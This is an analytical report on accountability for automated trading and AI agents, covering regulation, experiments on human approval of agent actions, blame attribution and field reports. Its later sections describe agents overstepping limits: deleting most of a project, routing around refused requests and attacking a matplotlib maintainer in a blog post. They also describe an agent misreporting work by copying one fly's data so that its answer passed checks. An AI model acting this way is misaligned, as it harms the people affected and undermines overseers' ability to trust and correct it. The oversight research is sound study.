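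The most ambitious American measure is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to track every order in US shares and options from its creation to its execution or cancellation. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* dates the first proposal to May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the Flash Crash. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on August 1, 2012, the day Knight's router failed. It required the exchanges and FINRA to build the database so that regulators could identify the customer behind each order.

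The Consolidated Audit Trail has been expensive and unpopular with the industry. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) puts its cost at $250 million a year and reports that a federal appeals court rejected the SEC's funding arrangement. The SEC has since approved a temporary funding model and cut the system back. In March 2026, the SEC allowed the operators to delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

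The SEC also stopped collecting personally identifiable information after critics warned that hackers could steal it. On November 20, 2026, it proposed to run the system itself with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Public comments are due by January 25, 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*), so brokers and exchanges still report under the old arrangement.

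The worry about hackers is reasonable, but these cuts make it harder to trace an order to a person. Police arrested Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. Under the new policy, the operators could have deleted the audit trail's data from that day long before his arrest, although the trail doesn't cover futures and so wouldn't have included his E-mini orders.

Britain tries to settle who is accountable before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, regulators must approve the people who take a firm's top jobs. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime also requires firms to certify every year that staff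 who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

Regulators have seldom punished senior managers over technology, but they did so after the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018 and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't done enough to make sure the supplier was ready for the move. Abarca had the authority to ask for better evidence, so the PRA fined someone who could have acted differently. The deployer of an AI agent could easily make the same kind of mistake by accepting a provider's assurances.

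### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Liability sometimes depends on what a person knew, but in automated trading, a trade may be over before anyone knows about it. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in February 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017 Quoine's staff failed to update some settings, and the exchange lost its normal supply of prices. Its software wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and it began selling their bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency, at whatever price it could get. B2C2's program had a standing offer to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price, and the exchange's software accepted it. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

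Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. In Singapore, this defence can work if the other party knew about the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority of the court looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a precaution for times when the program couldn't get market data, and he hadn't expected to exploit anyone's error, so Quoine lost on this point.

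One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Under the majority's approach, a programmer who gives no thought to other people's errors has no knowledge that can count against him, an awkward consequence that Mance's test avoids.

The majority's test suited this case because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected the programmer's decisions. The test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. The developer trained the model without any particular contract in mind, and the deployer may have given the agent only a goal, such as "sell our stock at a good price". Neither may have known anything about the offer the agent made. The deployer is still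 the more natural person to question, since she chose the goal and let the agent make offers, but a court would be judging her preparation more than her knowledge.

### What trading has that other agents lack

Markets have shown that people can remain accountable for machines they can't supervise step by step. They have had several advantages, though.

A trading program can only buy, sell, change an order or cancel one, and other software can check the price and quantity each time. Most of what a general-purpose agent does has no price or quantity to check. Saul, the agent running an iPhone app, had a hard spending limit of $350, but lies and spam cost almost nothing, so the limit couldn't prevent them.

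Trading firms also need a licence and enough capital to absorb losses, and regulators can inspect them before anything goes wrong. By contrast, almost anyone can use an AI agent. A dentist who rents a booking agent, for example, has no compliance department, and her regulator has probably never asked to see her software. Trades also leave matching records at the broker and the exchange, in formats that regulators specify, while audit logs for AI agents have no equivalent central system.

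AI agents should be easier to control than trading programs in one respect. A trading firm that slows its programs may lose money to faster rivals, but few of a letting agency's customers would mind if its AI agent waited an hour before paying a new account, which would give someone time to check with the contractor. Citigroup's algorithm did less damage because it was slow, and deployers could deliberately build similar delays into AI agents.

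### Financial regulators on AI agents

Regulators have mostly responded to AI agents by applying the rules they already have. In a December 2025 report on its oversight of brokers, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reason in so many steps that nobody could trace the result. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do, record their actions and decide where a person must step in. It added no new rules, and told firms that existing ones apply to AI as to any other technology. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks.

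Existing rules deal less well with market manipulation that no human intended. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without any human intending this. The US offence of spoofing requires intent, so if an agent discovered Sarao's technique by itself, prosecutors might have nobody to charge with spoofing. EU and British rules on market manipulation are better suited to this because regulators can act against misleading orders without proving intent, and RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms for signs of manipulation.

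The FCA has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI, partly because the Senior Managers regime already makes individuals accountable. Parliament's Treasury Committee was not satisfied, and in January 2026 it asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about an AI system to have taken reasonable steps. The request is fair. TSB's chief information officer could have demanded proof that a computer system was ready, but nobody has yet settled what would count as proof for an agent that may encounter situations no one has tested.

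## Experiments on human reviewers and on blame

A common substitute for proving that an agent is safe is to have a person approve its risky actions beforehand. Singapore's framework calls for such checkpoints, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can stop to ask for permission dozens of times a day. If something then goes wrong, the record shows who approved the action. In 2026, several researchers measured whether reviewers would notice such problems.

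### One dangerous command

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

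The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic compared them with its "auto mode", in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky ones) reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

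| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added little even as a backup to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is what you'd expect from approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole problem, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

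One likely reason is that the requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the approval request had told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

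Anthropic's experiment has several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A programmer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how it decided when the command would appear. If the testers who reached 50 requests were mostly those who clicked fastest, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

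Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for many of its customers. The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The human result is more robust, because people would still approve most of the dangerous commands even if their true rate of blocking them were three times as high.

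### Confident reviewers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), who had no such product to sell, found a similar weakness in a laboratory. In *Looks Fine to Me*, they gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

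The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They did better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had a list of requirements and time to compare the code with it. But in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught a defect and 3.5 when they missed one.

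A reviewer who tells an inquiry that he was sure the work was fine may therefore be honest, but his confidence is poor evidence that he checked it properly. Experience with AI agents didn't help, though skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Visible mistakes made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In some tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants caught a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it appeared in the very next task, but once in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are too small to show how quickly vigilance fades, but the results suggest a problem with reliable agents, because reviewers rarely see them fail and so are rarely reminded that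 they can.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not check the actions it takes along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

Reviewers may approve more of an agent's work over time because they are fatigued or because they have learned that the agent deserves more trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience, but couldn't rule out that the code had improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may approve requests out of habit or because they are under pressure to deliver. Anthropic's experiment avoids part of this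 difficulty because the swapped command was dangerous however well the agent had behaved before, so approving it was a mistake whatever the reviewer's reason.

### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Baum and colleagues expect an agent's principal to prepare this way, and trading firms do so by setting hard limits. Yan tested the idea on 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

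Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. They included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

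| Arrangement | People | Average requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection, mainly because they left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. Their rules therefore worked more like Citigroup's soft warnings than its hard blocks. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

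The second group's result casts just as much doubt on human review. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so any that went ahead in that group did so because a participant allowed it.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller might be glad of $12 travel insurance she hadn't asked for, and most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. It is harder to explain why about a third of the first group let it read private messages. The messages and money weren't real, so the participants had nothing at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

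The first group still blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, and the requests described the actions in plain language, so people had reason to check them and could understand them. This may explain the gap, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. It would make sense for people to review better when problems are common and easy to read about than when they are rare and technical.

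People in all three groups, including the one with the weakest protection, reported that they felt in control. A deployer who asks staff whether their permission system works could therefore get a reassuring answer even if other systems would protect better.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. That takes 100 minutes, which is tedious but possible. A firm with 50 such agents would receive 15,000 requests a day. Reviewing them would take about 83 hours, so the firm would need more than ten people doing nothing else for eight hours a day. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they approved every action. At that speed, the work would still take 33 hours.

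The cost might be worth it if the reviewers caught most of the harm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, so the 50 agents propose 300 harmful actions over 20 working days. At the rates from Anthropic's experiment, this is what would happen to them:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 51 | 249 |
| Person, overall average | 13.6% | 41 | 259 |
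| Person, after 50 requests | 5% | 15 | 285 |
| Automated check | 89% | 267 | 33 |
| Automated check and person | 89.6% | 269 | 31 |

Someone who reviews 300 requests in one sitting makes 250 decisions after the first 50, so 5% may be the most realistic of the human rates. Adding human reviewers to the automated check would take almost 1,700 hours over the 20 days and catch about two more harmful actions. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and real harmful actions may be harder for both people and the automated check to detect than the experiment's clearly dangerous commands.

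The firm could instead send its reviewers fewer requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Software gives each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer sees only the actions that score above a chosen threshold. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach 20% at the 65th request.

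With that capacity, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, including some that the software allowed without review. Doubling the capacity to 50 lowered these rates to 39% for reviewing everything and 22% for reviewing a selection.

The simulation involved no human reviewers, and its result depends heavily on the fatigue that Turan assumed. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than on an ordinary working day. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more requests, as Turan assumed, but they were far from perfect at the start. A shorter queue would help reviewers like them only if they also had more time or clearer information for each request.

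Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than this. If they disagree about as much, an inquiry could blame one reviewer for approving an action that a reasonable colleague would also have approved.

### Who gets the blame

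Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone on accidents. Psychologists have since tested whether people divide blame that way, starting with cases involving cars.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was driving correctly and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed the standby driver, and it made little difference whether this was a human or a machine.

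The result changed when the main driver didn't avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver didn't step in. People then blamed the human more than the machine. When a fully autonomous car made the mistake, people gave the car and its manufacturer an average blame score of about 76 out of 100. When a human on standby also failed to step in, the score fell to about 60. This is the crumple-zone pattern, and it gives manufacturers an uncomfortable incentive to keep a human on standby, since that person can absorb some of the blame for a crash even after failing to prevent it. The effect disappeared in a version where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

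These people might have assumed that the human could easily have stepped in. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this with 250 people in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They used a typical case of the handover problem, in which a car drove itself for a long time without trouble, then suddenly prompted the driver to take over, and the driver failed to. The driver was paying attention in some versions and looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming in others.

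Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't blame the driver any less. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car and its manufacturer 55 to 65 points less responsible than the driver. Some may have been blaming the driver for being distracted, which is reasonable if the driver chose the distraction, as in the case of Uber's safety driver or someone who reads the news at the wheel. But they blamed daydreaming drivers about as much, even though people don't choose to let their minds wander.

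A more recent study of AI agents found nearly the opposite. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

In a second experiment, with about 160 people, blame depended on who had chosen the method:

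| Who chose what | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants also blamed the user less when the story included other parties. If it mentioned a developer who had skipped the security tests, they rated the user as less of a cause but barely changed their view of the AI. If it described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed total of blame, and the user had asked for the same thing in both versions. So a deployer might look less guilty just because her lawyer describes the system in more detail.

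The human's role may explain why these results differ from those for cars. In the car studies, the standby driver was supposed to watch and step in, and visibly failed to do so. Carro and Lagnado's user only set a goal. An employee who has to approve an agent's actions is much more like the standby driver, so people would probably blame the employee more than they blamed that user. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments tested such an employee.

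Blaming the AI also leaves a practical problem, because a court can't make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system that deletes a company's data. They divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some of it. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked for a new division. Three jurors who had started with identical percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript ended up in different places:

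| | Victim | User | Provider | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| One juror afterwards | 10 | 35 | 55 | – |
| Another | 12 | 41 | 47 | – |
| The third | 25 | 45 | 30 | – |

Someone who thinks a provider should answer for its product will prefer the top revision. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. That figure includes revisions like the middle one, which scales up everyone's share in proportion. Only 27% of verdicts gave the user or victim more than a proportional increase, as the bottom revision does, and these are the better evidence of misplaced blame. The third juror even cut the provider's share, although the provider's conduct had not changed.

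So people may start by blaming the machine and still end up blaming a person with little control over it. When that person is the user, the result resembles a moral crumple zone. Blaming the victim is arguably worse, because she may lose part of her compensation.

### Who feels responsible

A reviewer's sense of responsibility matters too, because someone who feels responsible may take more care. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone had a problem on each of ten flights, and participants had seven seconds to choose what it should do. There were six possible actions, but software greyed out some as unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group. They could also reject all the available actions, but they almost never did.

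For the first nine flights, the software always left the correct action available. People with only one option made the best decisions and made them fastest. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked who was responsible for it. Those with one option felt much less responsible than everyone else. They didn't hold the drone's developer any more responsible to make up for it. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they shifted any responsibility to the AI.)

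The people with one option had reason to feel less responsible, since they could only accept what the software had chosen. It is more worrying that the others felt responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented. Two options were enough to produce this feeling, though people with two made no better decisions than people with six. A company could therefore make its reviewers feel responsible by adding a second button, without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

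### Safer systems with less for people to answer for

The drone supervisors performed best when they had nothing left to decide. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, deployers are in a similar position. A manager who wants to prevent harm should probably let the automated check review her agents' actions. If she kept the approval requests so that a person answered for each action, she would let through several times as much harm, on Anthropic's figures. But the automated check let through about one in nine dangerous commands, and when that happens, nobody has seen the command or can explain why it seemed acceptable.

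The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the testers who approved 910 dangerous commands couldn't have given much of an explanation either. Automated review at least keeps people like them out of the "moral crumple zone", where they would be blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

It also leaves other people to explain why they relied on the check and how they chose what the agent could reach if it failed. Claude Code lets an organisation list actions that the check must never allow, even when a user asks for them. A manager can answer for that list, much as a trading firm answers for its hard limits, provided she doesn't put everything off as Yan's participants did. But she can't easily judge how well the check works. If she relies on Anthropic's 89% figure, she is accepting a supplier's assurance, as TSB's chief information officer did, and Anthropic should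 answer for the check's performance.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes more sense if the reviews are few and the reviewer has time for them than if she is clicking through the same requests that Anthropic's testers misjudged. In Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory, people spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and about six on those where they missed one, though part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect. A manager with 100 minutes a day could do nine 11-minute reviews instead of glancing at 300 requests, and she could then give some account of her decision if one of the nine went wrong.

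## How people supervise agents in practice

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how closely to supervise an agent, and they change their habits as they get used to it. Most of the evidence concerns programmers, who can often test an agent's work by running it. A lawyer checking a contract that an agent drafted may have to redo much of the work, so she might supervise the agent quite differently.

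### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

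Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. Or they may have stopped checking for danger and interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common causes Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

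Interruptions may also have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Supervision depends partly on the agent, because Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. These stops help only if the agent recognises when it needs human input. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments.

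Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, about half of them in software engineering. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer. Claude made these judgements from the context of each action. In a sample that Anthropic checked, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. The true figure is therefore probably below 73%, unless customers review a lot of work later, where Anthropic can't see it. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

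The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample and Anthropic could only examine each action separately. Making a folder public is easy to reverse, for example, but if an earlier action put passwords in the folder, strangers may copy them before it is made private again.

### Single requests and whole plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of its requests to take single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work.

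A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of carelessness. But the rejected plans show that people push back when they have something they can judge. A plan is usually in plain language, so a programmer who knows what she wants can see when it doesn't match. She may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that she prevented harm.

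Many users had also chosen to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

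Baum and colleagues want an agent's principal to set limits in advance. A narrow standing rule can be a good example of such a limit, but permission to run any Python program sets hardly any limit and mostly removes the interruptions.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects.

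Cursor, which sells a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's, is also moving away from manual approval. It reports that its automated review interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. The 97% figure therefore describes an arrangement that fewer and fewer programmers use.

### What developers watch for

Usage records show that a user clicked "approve" but not whether she read the request, which researchers can ask about in a survey. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

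Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without a close look and were no more likely to use safeguards. If experienced users were moving their attention to where it matters most, we would expect these developers to have taken other precautions. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving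 actions less carefully than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It gives more support to the idea that people save their attention for what matters. In the survey, 77% of those who answered questions about permissions said they looked more closely at requests to change files, delete them or gain extra privileges. But a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said they decided not to read anything.

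Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that this needn't mean the agent broke a rule, since agents often look for an alternative when a user refuses. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

Both studies rely on self-reports, and people may overrate themselves. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but in the interviews, where people had to describe their understanding, almost half said it was partial or absent.

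The usage data and the surveys together suggest that developers still supervise the direction of the work, which explains the rejected plans and many of the interruptions. They pay much less attention to side effects, such as which files the agent deletes or which passwords it reads, so neither explanation is quite right. As a result, a developer can usually explain what she asked for but may have little idea what else the agent did.

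### The right number by the wrong method

Even a careful check of the finished work can miss how the agent did it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

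In one task, the agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they walked with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed, then average those results across the group. Instead, the agent copied one fly's data and used it for all the others. That fly happened to walk at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the team had set as correct.

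Suppose five flies walked at 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 8, which is also the speed of the third fly. An agent that measured only the third fly would report the right average without any data on the other four. If it measured only the fifth fly next time, it would report 14 instead of the average of 8.

The laboratory team found the problem only when it reviewed the steps the agent had taken. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A scientist who had checked only the number could have published it in good faith and then been unable to defend it when a colleague asked how much the flies varied.

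Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo's first check was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This check is quick, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It can also miss an error that shifts every label by one video frame. An agent can introduce this error when it moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. The legs still alternate on the plot, and the program reports no error.

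Passi and Singh divide oversight into four components:

- Knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of its steps as well as its results.
- Control over what it may do, including the tools and data it can use.
- Intervention in time to stop or repair a failure.

They argue that the fourth depends on the other three, and that the companies behind the agents they observed had put most of their effort into intervention. Adding a pause button is easier than helping a user understand when to press it. A user who has the button but doesn't know when to use it may end up in a moral crumple zone. Records of the agent's steps can help, though they are often too long and scattered for the user to follow.

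The fieldwork shows how much a proper check can involve, but not how often anyone needs one. Ryo's team also had unusual advantages, since it had designed the tasks, knew what good answers looked like and was looking for failures. It examined the agents' work after each run, so the study is less informative about people who supervise an agent live.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines side effects through 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, because Anthropic counted every action, while people report only the ones that go badly.

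The study also sorted the reports by cause, and they often had more than one. Problems with the user's review, such as automatic approval, contributed to 105 reports. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168, and weaknesses in the software that connects the model to the computer and is supposed to restrain it contributed to 218. Blaming the person who approved the action would therefore overlook most of the causes.

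In one case, a user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user should have to explain that risky choice, but the developer might also have to explain why the tool didn't offer a safer way to delete a few duplicates.

These proportions probably understate users' own failings somewhat. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in software. People who report a fault there have more reason to describe the product's failings than their own.

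Public reports also leave out harm that nobody notices. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys. Since nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, the study can't show how risky an ordinary session is.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

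Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. According to Willison (2026), the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on software called OpenClaw. In a post of about 1,100 words, the agent complained that Shambaugh had closed the proposal because he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media, and accused him of "gatekeeping". It later published an apology but left the original post online.

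Nobody knew who had deployed the agent, and the deployer later came forward only anonymously. Shambaugh published the deployer's explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The deployer had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and a blog where the deployer could read about its work. The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

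The deployer said they supervised the agent mostly through replies five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the deployer usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the deployer told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the deployer didn't explain why.

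The deployer also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down if it was right, and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the deployer didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh considered three explanations for the attack:

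| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without direction | 75% | The agent was active for 59 hours without a break, and said that guidance came only afterwards |
| The deployer ordered or approved it | 20% | The deployer is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout, and may have invented the explanation |
| A person was pretending to be an agent | 5% | People had often posed as agents elsewhere |

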